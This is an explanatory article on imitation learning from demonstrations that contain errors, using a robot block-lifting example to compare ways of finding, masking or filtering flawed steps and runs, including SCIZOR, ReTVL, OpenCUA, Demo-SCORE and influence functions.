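# Learning from demonstrations that include failed trajectories

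## What counts as a failed demonstration and why it misleads a learner

Imitation learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task by example. A person performs the task, a recorder stores what the person did, and an algorithm turns the recordings into a rule for acting. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) lists among the early successes ALVINN, a small neural network from 1988 that learned to steer a vehicle from camera images and drove across North America. Imitation learning is appealing because many people can show a robot what to do without knowing how to program one. But a recording holds everything the person did, including errors and other motions a learner should not imitate.

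### States, actions and what the learner sees

Suppose an operator controls a robot arm remotely (teleoperation) to grasp a block and lift it. The *state* at any moment is the position of the arm, the gripper and the block, or camera images used in place of these positions. The *action* is the operator's command. A *demonstration*, or *trajectory*, is the recorded sequence of states and actions. Miyamoto, Suzuki and Ogata (2026), in *How to Utilize Failure Demo Data?*, recorded almost exactly this task in simulation. An operator used a 3D mouse to steer a seven-joint arm toward a 4 cm cube, and a run succeeded if the cube rose more than 4 cm above the table. The researchers kept 50 successful runs and 50 failed ones.

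The usual formal model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule $T(s'|s,a)$ for how actions change the state, a reward $R(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. A *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Its *return* on one run is $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)$, and its *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$. For the block, the simplest reward is 1 once the block is in the air and 0 before that. A fuller reward would also subtract a penalty for hitting the table.

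Osa and colleagues divide the field into two branches. *Behavior cloning* copies the actions directly. It fits a policy with parameters $\theta$ to the data set $D$ by minimizing

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}\,[\ell(\pi_\theta(s), a)],$$

where $\ell$ measures the gap between predicted and recorded action. Ciftci, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Small Mistakes Matter*, point out that this objective gives every recorded state the same weight. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) works backward instead: given the process without its reward, it looks for the reward that best explains the recordings. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the problem has many answers, since even a reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behavior. An IRL method therefore has to add an assumption about how the demonstrator chooses, and errors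 do their damage through that assumption. The common Boltzmann model, for instance, makes costly actions exponentially rare, so a single bad slip can pull the inferred reward a long way.

Both branches start from the recorded action. The intended action appears nowhere in the data.

### Five kinds of error

People use "failed demonstration" for several different things, and it helps to sort them by cause.

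The mildest kind of failure is a slip in an otherwise good run. Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, defined a slip as an action the person did not intend, and classified roughly 1,000 incidents. Some came from misreading the situation, others from a familiar habit taking over or a correct action triggered too early. In the block task, the operator might nudge the mouse sideways for one step during the long reach, then correct the error through ordinary steering. Apart from that step, the run reveals nearly everything about the operator's intent.

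Whether an error causes failure depends largely on where in the task it occurs, so the number of errors is a poor guide to the number of failures. Ciftci and colleagues trained an adversary to add small, bounded disturbances to a cloned policy's actions, then scored each state by how much the worst disturbance raised the chance of failure. In a hammering task, the score peaked just before the grasp, as the gripper lined up over the handle. The robot can often recover from errors of similar size during the earlier reach.

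In a second case, the operator notices a slip and corrects it. For example, the fingers close beside the block, and the operator opens them, realigns and tries again. Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery*, released a set of real-robot recordings with the erroneous frames marked. They found mistakes, such as empty grasps and drops, in 18 of 1,953 expert demonstrations of parcel handling and 66 of 959 with medicine bottles. All of those runs ended in success, so labels that record only the outcome would not reveal the mistakes. These runs are arguably the most informative of the five kinds, because the operator's correction shows which action was wrong and what should have replaced it. They also include states that never occur in a clean run.

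A run that ends in a crash or a timeout also counts as a failed demonstration. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) describes teleoperated episodes of at most 30 seconds that stop at completion, at a declared failure or when time runs out. Each episode gets a reward of +1 or −1 depending on how it ended, so a good reach toward a block gets −1 if the block later skids away. The early part of a failed run usually still shows the goal, and a timed-out run may contain slow actions but no wrong ones.

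A steady bias or a mistaken belief is harder for a learner to detect. In *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, Reason distinguishes slips, where the action departs from the plan, from mistakes, where the action follows an inadequate plan. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead of 0.5 has slipped, while one who applies the wrong dosing formula has made a mistake. Suppose the camera angle makes the block look a centimeter further left than it is, so the operator aims a centimeter left in every run. The recordings show roughly what the goal is, but the offset is just as consistent. From the actions alone, a learner can't distinguish this operator from one who prefers the left edge, and more recordings from the same operator don't help.

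The last kind is a recording fault, where the operator did nothing wrong. Inspectors checked *RoboMIND* (Wu, Hou and colleagues, 2024), a collection of 107,000 teleoperated and simulated runs, for lost or frozen frames, distorted images and grippers that left the camera's view. If the picture freezes while the operator keeps moving, the file pairs new commands with an old image. The commands still reflect what the operator intended, but behavior cloning trains on these pairs and so learns to match the commands to the wrong image.

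Real cases can belong to more than one kind. In one rejected RoboMIND run, the gripper opened unexpectedly and dropped a carrot, presumably because the operator triggered it by accident. The run is a failed trajectory because of its result, and its cause also makes it a slip.

### What copying does with the errors

Suppose 2% of the recorded actions are slips, scattered independently, and the clone reproduces the recorded frequencies. The chance of at least one slip is then $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or about 64%, in a 50-step task and about 98% in a 200-step task.

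The 2% is a round number but a plausible one. Of the roughly 899,000 frames in Wang and colleagues' bottle recordings, annotators marked 22,002 as errors, or 2.4%. (Some of these errors were made by a policy, because the set includes 244 runs in which a policy acted and a human stepped in to correct it.) For the parcels the share was only 0.06%. The independence assumption is the weaker part of the calculation. The bottle errors came in stretches averaging 55 frames, just under two seconds, and only about 20% of the runs contained any. Independent errors at the same rate would have affected practically every run, so clustering leaves fewer runs with errors but makes the errors in those runs last longer.

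A human with a 2% slip rate slips as often as the clone does, but Norman observed that people catch many slips as they make them. A clone has few examples of how to act after a slip. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives a misaligned grasp as an example of a small error that leads to observations outside the training data, where further errors become more likely.

There is some theoretical dispute about how badly this compounds. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) shows that cloning a deterministic expert need not get worse with task length. It also shows that if the clone still mismatches a share $\varepsilon$ of the expert's actions, the loss can be on the order of $R \cdot H \cdot \varepsilon$, where $H$ is the number of steps and $R$ is the most reward a run can earn. For 50 steps and a 2% mismatch, that is on the order of the entire reward. With continuous actions, such as joint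 velocities, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple cloning methods can grow exponentially with task length. These are worst cases, but they suggest that the main concern is a small, persistent departure from the intended policy. Copied slips are such a departure, because adding more data with the same 2% of slips does not reduce their share.

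Copying can also go wrong without reproducing any recorded action. *Diffusion-2BC* (2026) notes that a clone trained on squared error learns the mean of the demonstrated actions. Say the block sits with a corner toward the gripper. Half the operators turn the wrist 45° clockwise and half turn it 45° counterclockwise, and either way the fingers end up flat against two faces. The clone minimizes

$$\tfrac12(a-45)^2 + \tfrac12(a+45)^2 = a^2 + 2025,$$

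which is smallest at $a = 0$. It leaves the wrist where it was and closes on the corners, which nobody demonstrated. Both groups of operators were right, so a failing clone is no proof of failed demonstrations.

The same averaging turns occasional slips in the demonstrations into a smaller error in every command. If the intended command is 1 mm forward and 2% of the recorded commands are slips of 20 mm backward, the mean is $0.98 \times 1 - 0.02 \times 20 = 0.58$ mm. The clone outputs this mean, so it never makes the slip but falls 42% short of the intended command every time. Policies that generate a whole distribution of actions can keep the alternatives separate. However, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) find in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* that, to cover many separate alternatives, some of these policies must either make very sharp transitions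 between them or produce undemonstrated actions in between.

Failed runs do not always hurt a learner. When Miyamoto and colleagues trained an ordinary cloning model on their 50 successes, it lifted the cube in 71.0% of trials. When they added all 50 failures, the rate was 71.6%. The spread across training runs widened from about 3 to 5 percentage points, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect in either direction, but the failures clearly did not ruin the policy, even though they made up half the data. One plausible reason is that the failed runs still contained a lot of competent reaching.

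### Two ways to describe a contaminated data set

The first description is a mixture. It rests on the *occupancy measure*, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = \pi(a|s)\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s \mid \pi).$$

Multiplying by $(1-\gamma)$ turns this into a probability distribution. Wu, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning from Imperfect Demonstration*, write the distribution of the recorded pairs as

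$$p = \alpha\, p_{\text{opt}} + (1-\alpha)\, p_{\text{non}}.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share that comes from an optimal policy, and $p_{\text{non}}$ pools all the others. A learner that matches $p$ as a whole copies both parts.

The overall share can flatter the data. Let $\alpha$ be 0.9, and consider a state with the gripper jammed against the table, which good operators visit 0.1% of the time and poor ones 2%. The good operators supply $0.9 \times 0.001 = 0.0009$ of the data there and the poor ones $0.1 \times 0.02 = 0.002$. In a data set that is 90% good, 69% of what the learner sees in that state comes from the poor operators. (The good share at a particular state-action pair is its confidence score, which weighting methods try to estimate.)

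The second description comes from robust statistics and assumes much less. A fraction $\epsilon$ of the data, called the *contamination fraction*, is arbitrary. It may follow no distribution, and an adversary may even have chosen it after seeing the rest. The remaining $1-\epsilon$ is sound. Guarantees under this model cover the worst case and generally require $\epsilon$ to be below one half, since otherwise the bad data could be indistinguishable from the good.

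The value of $\epsilon$ depends heavily on whether we count steps or whole runs. If slips occur independently on 2% of steps, $\epsilon$ is 0.02 when we count steps and 0.64 when we count 50-step runs, because one slip is enough to make a run bad. A method that tolerates a minority of bad trajectories may therefore not help, even though 98% of the steps are correct.

Scattered slips and crashed runs suit the mixture description, while recording faults look more like arbitrary outliers. Neither description fits a bias that all the operators share, because no uncontaminated majority exists. Reason's observation that human errors are recurrent and predictable also counts against treating slips as noise that cancels out. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) constructs a case where errors do not cancel out. The expert always takes the first of two actions, and corruption replaces a fraction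 of the expert's labels with the second. A learner that occasionally takes the second action by mistake is then hard to tell from a correct one, because its errors look like the corrupted labels.

### What it means to recover the intended behavior

A claim that a method recovered the intended behavior can refer to task success, return or the reward function. In a block-lifting task, success is the share of trials in which the block ends up in the air. Return is the total true reward, which may also depend on speed or damage. Recovering the reward function means inferring one that ranks behaviors as the demonstrator would.

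A robot can easily do well on one of three measures (success rate, return and accuracy of the inferred reward) and poorly on another. An arm that slams the table and then lifts the block every time has a success rate of 100% but may earn a lower return than one that lifts gently nine times in ten. An inferred reward for closing the fingers at one fixed spot can produce perfect success until somebody moves the block. A robot with a correct reward but a poor planner can still drop the block.

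Arora and Doshi criticize most ways of measuring accuracy in IRL. Comparing reward values is misleading because rescaling a reward or adding a constant leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Comparing policies state by state can understate a difference in the one state that matters. They prefer to measure the gap in value between the expert's policy and the learned one under the true reward, $\|V^{\pi_E} - V^{\hat\pi_E}\|$. This measure works mostly on test problems, because it requires knowing the true reward.

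Scoring an arm by how often it agrees with the recorded actions can reward it for copying the operator's mistakes. If 2% of the recorded actions are slips, an arm that always does what the operator meant agrees with 98% of the recording, while an arm that copies every slip agrees with 100%. *Physical AI* recommends running full trials of the task alongside any such score.

Which methods are available depends on whether anyone has marked the errors, and whether the marks apply to whole runs or single steps. If the errors are marked, a learner can drop the bad data, give it less weight or train against it. Otherwise, it has to assume something about the errors, such as that they are a minority. Methods also differ in whether they learn a policy or a reward. A policy is enough if a robot arm will keep lifting the same block from the same table. Arora and Doshi argue that a reward carries over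 better when the surroundings change. But many rewards can fit the same recordings, so anyone who wants to learn one has to determine which the operator was pursuing.

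## Finding and marking the steps that went wrong

A mark can cover a whole run, a segment of it or a single step. Whole-run marks can often be automated. In the block task, for instance, a program can check whether the cube ended up above the table. Segment marks take more work because a person or a script has to cut the run into parts first. Step marks usually require somebody to watch the recording and judge each action. For *CUADebug* (2026), which studies failed runs by computer-use agents (programs that operate a computer through screenshots, clicks and keystrokes), human experts marked the step that caused the failure in each of 204 runs. They also recorded the type of error, the evidence for it, a remedy and their own confidence. Marking runs this way is feasible for a benchmark, but much less so for a training set of 20,000 runs.

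An outcome label applies to every step in a run, good or bad. Suppose an operator makes 79 good moves toward a block, closes the gripper beside it at step 80 and then runs out of time. If the run is labeled −1, the 79 good moves are too. More data helps only partly. If the same approach occurs in 50 successful runs (+1) and 50 failed ones, its average label is 0, while a botched grasp that occurs only in failed runs averages −1. The averages correctly rank the grasp below the approach, but they still make a flawless approach look mediocre. When the states are camera images and there are only a few dozen demonstrations, hardly any state recurs often enough to average over. Outcome labels also assign +1 to any errors in successful runs.

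### One run, marked three ways

Now suppose the operator has more time and notices the miss. Steps 1–79 bring the gripper to the block. At step 80 the gripper closes its fingers beside the block, and the operator raises it empty through step 89. At step 90 the operator starts back down, opens the fingers, realigns and grasps properly, and by step 100 the block is in the air. The ten steps from 80 to 89 are wrong and the other 90 are right, including the 11 steps of the correction. For segment marking, suppose the reach covers steps 1–60 and the grasp and lift cover steps 61–100.

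| Marking | Steps kept | Wrong steps kept | Correct steps lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole run, by outcome | 1–100 | 10 | 0 |
| Whole run, rejecting any error | none | 0 | 90 |
| Segment | 1–60 | 0 | 30 |
| Single step | 1–79 and 90–100 | 0 | 0 |

Segment marking loses 19 good steps before the error and the entire correction after it. Step marking looks perfect only because the example assumes we know exactly where the error starts and ends. In practice, a method has to estimate this, and the estimate is usually imprecise.

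### Comparing segments with good ones

One way to salvage parts of a failed run is to look for parts that resemble successful runs. *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations with Self-Supervision for Robotic Manipulation* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does this with a method called SSDF. The method first trains a transformer, a neural network suited to sequences, on both a set of expert runs and a separate set of imperfect ones. The transformer learns to fill in missing images, robot positions and actions, and to predict the next action. It then converts the end of each short segment into three lists of features, one each for the images, the robot's position and the action.

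The similarity between an imperfect segment and an expert segment is the negative of the sum of the distances between their three feature lists. Each imperfect segment's score is its similarity to the closest expert segment, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Segments that score above 0.9 join the expert data in training, weighted by their scores.

Success depends heavily on the threshold. On a simulated cube-stacking task, a transformer that cloned only the 300 expert runs succeeded 81.6% of the time. Setting the threshold to 0 kept all 180,000 imperfect samples and reduced success to 17.2%, even though poor samples carried lower weights. A threshold of 0.9 kept about 5% of the samples and raised success to 88.0%, while 0.99 kept almost none and gave 83.6%. Some of the gain came from the pretraining, since a version that used the imperfect data only for pretraining reached 84.0%.

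The 17.2% figure is a counterexample to Miyamoto and colleagues' finding that adding failed runs did no harm. Failed runs made up half of their data, whereas here imperfect runs outnumbered expert runs three to one, and a third of the imperfect runs came from an agent that never succeeded.

Using 30 successful and 70 failed human demonstrations per task, Wu and colleagues raised a real robot arm's average success rate over five tasks from 39% to 45%. The improvement is modest, but it came from recordings that most projects would throw away.

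A similarity score is likely to rate corrections too low. If the experts never missed the block, no expert segment shows them backing off from a missed grasp, so the correction gets a low score along with the miss.

Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues (2026), in *Good in Bad (GiB)*, do without a separate expert set and assume instead that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones. Their method begins by scoring whole runs. It trains a clone and, at the same time, learns a weight for each run, which ends up near 1 if the run's actions, path and end state agree with the majority and near 0 if they don't. A script then cuts every run into subtasks, using cues such as the gripper opening. For each subtask, the method fits a Gaussian distribution with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ to the features of the runs with weight 1. It measures how far the features $z$ of any step lie from that distribution:

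$$d(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}.$$

One method uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures a deviation relative to the usual spread among good runs. If good runs vary a lot in the path of the reach but very little in the angle of the grasp, an unusual path adds little to the distance and an unusual angle adds a lot. The method averages the distance over each subtask and drops the subtasks with the highest averages, so it can remove a bad subtask from a run that looked good overall.

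The evidence that this beats dropping whole runs is mixed. In simulation, the researchers combined expert runs with runs by five people who had no technical background. Policies trained on the novices' recordings often never succeeded, so the expert runs helped meet the method's assumption that most of the data is good. Averaged over four tasks, a policy trained on everything succeeded 65% of the time. Dropping the runs known to be bad gave 71%, as did the method's first stage, and the full method gave 73%. Results varied by about 3 points between training runs, so the full method's 2-point gain may be noise.

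On a real arm that puts a piece of broccoli in a drawer and closes it, the gap was much wider, with success rates of 15% using all the data, 45% using the first stage alone and 70% using the full method. But two of the researchers recorded all the runs for this test and imitated common mistakes in the bad ones. A policy trained on exactly the 40 good runs also succeeded only 15% of the time. It is hard to see why the first stage, which learns to guess which runs are bad, should work three times as well as knowing which ones are, so something else about the training or the trials probably contributed.

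The script expects a fixed number of subtasks, and Sojib and colleagues note that the segments can become misaligned when a user retries a failed step. In the example run, the gripper opens again during the correction, and a script that relies on gripper cues could mark this as the end of a subtask. The step-by-step distances do show some sign of recovery. In one coffee-making run, the distance peaked as the robot nudged a pod upright, then declined over the next 200 steps. Averaging over the subtask removes this pattern, and the researchers leave its use to future work.

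### Looking for lost progress

Similarity makes anything unusual suspect, including a good correction. A different approach is to ask whether the task moved forward. Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *SCIZOR*, train a network to look at two images from the same run and estimate how much time separates them. It picks one of five ranges, from under half a second to over five seconds. Nobody has to label anything, because the recording's clock supplies the answers. The researchers then apply the network to two-second windows. If a window lasts $T$ seconds and the network estimates $T_p$ seconds' worth of progress, the window's score is

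$$V = T - T_p.$$

If the example run has five steps per second, steps 80 to 90 fill one two-second window. The gripper is at the block when the window begins and in the air, empty, when it ends. If the network estimates half a second of ordinary progress, the score is $2 - 0.5 = 1.5$, whereas a normal window would score about 0.

Each window then shares its score equally among its steps, and each step adds up its shares from all the windows that contain it to get $\hat V_t$. Since the windows overlap, good steps up to two seconds before or after the error pick up part of its score. The next operation spreads scores further in time, with a discount factor $\gamma$:

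$$V_i = \sum_{t=0}^{i} \gamma^{\,i-t}\, \hat V_t.$$

Half of a step's final score is $V_i$ and the other half is the average over its run, so training is more likely to skip steps in a generally poor run. It skips every step with a score above 0.58.

The discounting could be a problem for corrections. In the formula as printed, the score at step 90 includes discounted scores from steps 80 to 89, so evidence of an error moves forward. Zhang and colleagues describe the opposite, with evidence moving backward from a bad state to the actions that led there. If the code follows the formula, the error raises the scores of the first steps of the correction, and they may well be removed along with it.

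Even so, SCIZOR raised success rates compared with training on all the data. The gain was 5.4 percentage points on RoboMimic (simulated tasks with demonstrators of varying skill), 8.1 points with a large pool of real-robot data, and 32.9 points on Sirius-Fleet, a set of 1,500 real runs in which a policy acted and people intervened. However, SCIZOR also removes near-duplicate steps. When it removed only poor steps, while keeping the total amount of data removed the same, the gain on Sirius-Fleet was 17.5 points, a little over half the gain from the full method.

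The clearest advantage of marking steps over marking runs also came on Sirius-Fleet. SCIZOR beat DemInf, a method that discards whole runs, by 19.2 points on that dataset, but did not beat it on RoboMimic. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the way RoboMimic sorts its runs into three levels of quality, which suits a whole-run score, whereas Sirius-Fleet has good and bad actions within the same run.

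The researchers looked through 100 runs that the method had flagged in each of these two data sets, and the largest categories were slow motion, failed grasps or drops, and pauses. Slow motion is not always an error. Ciftci and colleagues found that small errors matter most just before a grasp, so a careful operator might sensibly slow down there. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related limit: stirring a pot or waiting for food to cook involves long stretches with no visible progress.

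A retry is more specific evidence, because operators rarely try again unless something went wrong. *Beyond Monotonic Progress* (Qin, Lu and colleagues, 2026) builds on this with a method called ReTVL. Annotators mark only the moment when a correction begins, which is step 90 in the example. They don't mark where the error starts or where the recovery ends, because different annotators may place those boundaries differently.

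The researchers use the marks to train a value model, a network that estimates from recent images how far along the task is, from 0 to 1. The usual training target for such a model is steady progress, so step $t$ of a successful $T$-step run gets $t/T$. In the example, that target climbs from 0.80 to 0.89 while the operator raises an empty gripper. ReTVL uses this target only away from retries. Near a retry, it takes pairs of moments and trains the model to put moments somewhat before or after the mark above moments close to it. If $V^+$ is the estimate for the moment that should rank higher and $V^-$ the estimate for the other, each pair adds the loss

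$$-w \log \sigma\!\left(\frac{V^+ - V^-}{\tau}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\tau$ sets how sharp the comparison is, and $w$ shrinks for pairs that reach further from the mark. The estimated value then dips during the error and climbs again during the correction.

The policy learns by weighted behavior cloning. Each short chunk of actions gets a weight between 0 and 1 based on how much the value rises over the chunk. An average rise gets 0.5. A chunk where the value falls gets a weight near 0. A chunk where it recovers steeply gets an above-average weight, so a correction can count for more than an ordinary step.

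Qin and colleagues tested this on four tasks with a real arm. For each task, they trained the value model on 30 annotated runs and used it to weight a larger set of 200 runs (80 for the simplest task). Over 80 trials, plain cloning succeeded 41% of the time, weighting with a model of steady progress 63%, and ReTVL 80%. ReTVL seems to have done better because it detected errors that the steady-progress model mostly missed. On actions that people had marked as bad, the steady-progress model put an average weight of 0.54, about what it would give an average action, while ReTVL put 0.11.

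When the researchers wrote dips directly into the progress targets instead of comparing pairs, the model's score for ranking moments before a mistake above the retry fell from 0.74 to 0.49. The method assumes that a correction works. Qin and colleagues note that exploratory retries and failed corrections may not produce the dip and rebound it relies on.

### Misclicks in recorded computer use

Errors in computer use are easier to locate in one respect, because each action is discrete and has a screen before and after it. *OpenCUA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AgentNet, a dataset of 22,625 tasks that people recorded on their own computers. Earlier projects had required flawless recordings from annotators. *OpenCUA* dropped that requirement on the grounds that mistakes are useful if somebody can identify them.

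A task can produce thousands of raw mouse and keyboard events, which software reduces to an average of 18.6 actions per task. The software pairs each click with the last distinct screen from before the pointer began to move, because a later screen might show the pointer already on the right button and reveal where to click.

A language model (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then reviews every step. It compares the screenshots before and after the action and checks the action's code and a generated explanation of it. If the step looks wrong or redundant, the model writes down the reason, and the step is ignored during training. If the step looks right, the model describes what changed on the screen. Recording the tasks took six months and cost about $20,000. The reviews and explanations cost about $0.60 per task, or roughly 3 cents per step, and brought the total for the data set to about $32,000.

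A misclick excluded from the training loss can still appear as context for later steps. In each training example, the agent predicts one step and the loss is computed only on that output, while earlier actions appear as text and recent screens as images. Wang and colleagues show an example in which the agent recognizes a previous mistake and fixes it, so mistaken steps apparently remain in the history. If a user opens the wrong menu and then closes it, the agent is trained to predict only the closing step.

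The evidence for this design is encouraging but indirect. On OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, adding the reflective explanations raised the success rate from 11.5% to 15.3%, and Wang and colleagues conjecture that better self-correction explains the gain. But the comparison also changed the kind of reasoning the agent learned to write, so it doesn't isolate the effect of ignoring mistaken steps. The finished agents were still poor at noticing their own errors. For example, an agent might insert text one character off and judge the edit correct.

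Screenshots also can't reveal every mistake. If someone clicks the 12th in a calendar when they meant the 13th, the screen changes exactly as it would after a correct click. The reviewing model can catch the mistake only if the task description mentions the date.

Several projects from 2026 use similar reviews, mostly on runs that agents produced. In *MemGUI-Agent* (2026), which covers agents for mobile apps, an evaluator labels every step of a run as reasonable or unreasonable, and only the reasonable steps become training examples. *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (2026), which covers agents that operate graphical interfaces, uses two automatic critics to remove wrong steps from both successful and failed runs. One checks whether a step fits the plan, and the other checks whether the agent executed it correctly. *EvoCUA* (2026), which draws on more than a thousand training experiments,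 reports that when redundant steps were not strictly filtered out of successful runs, agents learned conflicting actions for the same screen or clicked the same spot endlessly.

### Keeping the correction

With steps 80 to 89 removed from the example run, the learner doesn't have to reproduce the missed grasp, but it still has to learn what to do at step 90, when the gripper is empty in the air and the block is still on the table. Clean demonstrations don't contain that state, but a cloned policy can easily reach it through its own error. *Global overview of Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the inability to learn to recover from failures the main issue with plain supervised imitation. A correction provides the missing example of recovery.

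*Terminal Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that work on the command line, finds that recoverable failures are underrepresented in training data. A filter that keeps only clean, successful runs can remove failed installations, version conflicts and rollbacks, which show more about recovery than the final successful commands do.

Deleting the erroneous steps is enough if the policy acts only on the current state and that state shows what went wrong. Many policies also use recent history, and for them the deletion leaves a gap in the input. Suppose a policy receives the last three images, and steps 80 to 89 have been deleted. Its training input at step 90 then consists of the images from steps 78, 79 and 90, in which the gripper hovers by the block and then suddenly appears higher up. In real use, the policy would receive steps 88, 89 and 90, so it has learned to recover from a sequence that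 never happens.

Masking avoids this by leaving the wrong actions in the history but giving them no weight in training:

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t).$$

Here $h_t$ is the full history up to step $t$, errors included, and $m_t$ is 0 for a wrong step and 1 for any other. The wrong action gets no direct encouragement. (It gets no direct penalty either, though other methods do train a policy away from marked errors.)

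*SWE-Lego* (2026) applies masking to coding agents, whose errors are easy to find because the terminal prints error messages. It uses a text pattern to detect these messages and masks the responses that caused them. Errors from running tests or deliberately reproducing a bug are exempt because they are a normal part of the work. Masking improved performance by over 2 percentage points. *RS-Claw-Evolution* (2026) does much the same for agents that analyze remote-sensing data, and keeps the feedback from each error in the history so that the agent can learn to diagnose it. *VeriGraph* (2026), on data-analysis agents, keeps a flawed history when the next step corrects or safely bypasses the mistake, but drops a run if more than half of its code cells fail.

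History matters even more when the current state doesn't show the error. Suppose a user changes the wrong setting, closes the window and reopens it a few steps later to change the setting back. If the history leaves out the original mistake, nothing on the screen explains why the user reopened the window, so the agent may learn to open settings windows at random.

When a policy outputs several actions at once, a wrong step also affects training examples that start before it. If steps 80 to 89 are wrong and each example contains ten consecutive actions, every example that starts between steps 71 and 89 includes at least one wrong action. Dropping all of these examples loses nine good starting points, 71 to 79, unless the method can mask individual actions within an example. The correction is kept either way, since the example that starts at step 90 contains only correct actions.

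A boundary that falls too late does more harm. If the marked error runs to step 95 instead of step 89, the gripper is probably open and back over the block by step 96, so the remaining steps look like the end of an ordinary grasp. The learner gets another example of grasping but none of what to do when the gripper is empty and in the air. A segment mark has the same effect, and SCIZOR's overlapping windows might too. ReTVL largely avoids the problem because its annotators mark the start of the correction directly.

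If the run ends at the error, it contains no correction to keep. Marking the steps can still preserve the first 79 for training, but examples of what to do after a missed grasp have to come from another recording.

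## Removing whole demonstrations before training

Judging every step takes labor or a reliable model of the task, so many projects filter whole demonstrations instead. They score each demonstration, drop the worst and train on the rest. This also discards the good steps in the dropped demonstrations, which segment-level filters are meant to keep, but it works with any learning algorithm because only the training set changes.

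### Keeping only the successes

The simplest filter keeps the runs that completed the task, so it needs only an outcome label for each one. But a successful run can still contain mistakes, such as a collision. *Trusting Imagined Futures* (2026) describes a test on a real robot in which a reward model picked one recorded run from each of 60 groups of five. Of the runs it picked, 45 (75.0%) completed the task, but only 35 (58.3%) did so cleanly, meaning with a stable final state and no collision, contact with the wrong object or unnecessary recovery. A success filter would keep all 45, including the 10 flawed ones. In one pair of runs, the robot pushed a block across the target line both times but hit an obstacle in one of them.

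A success filter also removes a larger share of runs from difficult situations than from easy ones. Suppose the block starts at the far edge of the table in 10% of runs, and operators succeed in 20% of those and 90% of the others. Filtering reduces the far-edge runs from 10% of the data to $0.02/(0.02+0.81)$, or 2.4%. The filter also discards failed runs that were fine until the last few seconds.

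### Demo-SCORE: using the policy's own trials

Some successful demonstrations are hard for a robot to copy. For example, a person can pick up a spoon by the edge of its head, but the spoon tends to slip when a robot tries the same grip. *Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (Chen, Lessing and colleagues, 2025) presents Demo-SCORE, a method that starts with only successful demonstrations and looks for such cases among them.

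Demo-SCORE first trains a policy on all the demonstrations and saves it at several points during training. The robot then tries the task with each saved version, and a person or an automated check records whether each trial (or rollout) succeeded. The method trains a separate small classifier on the trials from each version except the last. Each classifier estimates the probability $q(s)$ that the robot's state $s$ at a single moment came from a successful trial. Demo-SCORE keeps the classifier that predicts best on the last version's trials, which guards against choosing one that has only learned the quirks of a single version.

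Each demonstration then gets the average estimate over its $T$ steps:

$$\bar q = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} q(s_t).$$

A demonstration stays if $\bar q$ exceeds the classifier's average output over all states in the trials used to train the classifier. The final policy trains on the remaining demonstrations. The cutoff depends on the data, so the share removed varies a lot. On a task of fitting a square nut over a peg, it ranged from 16% to 67%, depending on the mix of demonstrations.

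Chen and colleagues report that filtering out demonstrations raised success rates by an average of 15 to 35 percentage points over training on all of them. On the square-peg task, the average success rate rose from 79.9% to 94.4%, with 256 trials per policy. Keeping all the demonstrations and adding the policy's own successful trials gave 88.2%, so the unreliable demonstrations still did some harm. On four real-robot tasks, the gains ranged from 15 to 40 points, with 30 trials per policy. The filter tended to remove demonstrations of approaching a strawberry from above or gripping a pen by the edge of its cap, both of which the robot copied badly.

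Choosing the classifier using trials from a different saved version matters, since success on the square-peg task fell to 88.5% without that step. The number of trials matters less, since success was still 92.0% with only 10 per saved version.

Demo-SCORE seems better suited to finding bad strategies than brief slips. If the classifier scores 95 steps of a run at 0.9 and the other five at 0.1, the average is still 0.86. Much of the test data suited the method because it mixed distinct ways of grasping the same object. The method also needs both successful and failed trials, and the robot's states have to differ between them.

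### CUPID: estimating influence on return

Demo-SCORE finds states that accompany failure, which may not be what caused it. A more direct approach is to leave out one demonstration, retrain and see whether the policy improves. For 300 demonstrations, that means retraining 300 times. An *influence function* approximates the result from a single trained model:

$$\Psi(\hat z, z) = -\nabla_\theta f(\hat z;\theta)^\top\, H_\theta^{-1}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(z;\theta).$$

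Here $z$ is a training example, $\ell$ is its loss, $\theta$ is the model's parameters, and $f$ is any measure of performance on a test case $\hat z$. $H_\theta$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. From right to left, the last gradient describes how the example pushes on the parameters, the inverse matrix converts that push into how far the parameters would move given the rest of the data, and the first gradient converts that movement into a change in performance. $\Psi$ is therefore the rate at which performance changes as the example's weight in training increases. With $n$ examples, deleting one changes performance by about $-\Psi/n$.

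The earlier example of 100 recorded commands, 98 of them 1 mm forward and 2 slips of 20 mm backward, provides a quick check of the formula. A clone with a single parameter outputs their mean, 0.58 mm. With the loss $\tfrac12(\theta-a)^2$, the matrix $H_\theta$ is 1, and the formula predicts that deleting one slip raises the output by $(0.58+20)/100 = 0.206$ mm, to 0.786 mm. Retraining on the other 99 commands gives $78/99 = 0.788$ mm. The approximation is rougher for a neural network, where the full matrix is too large to compute and training rarely stops at an exact minimum.

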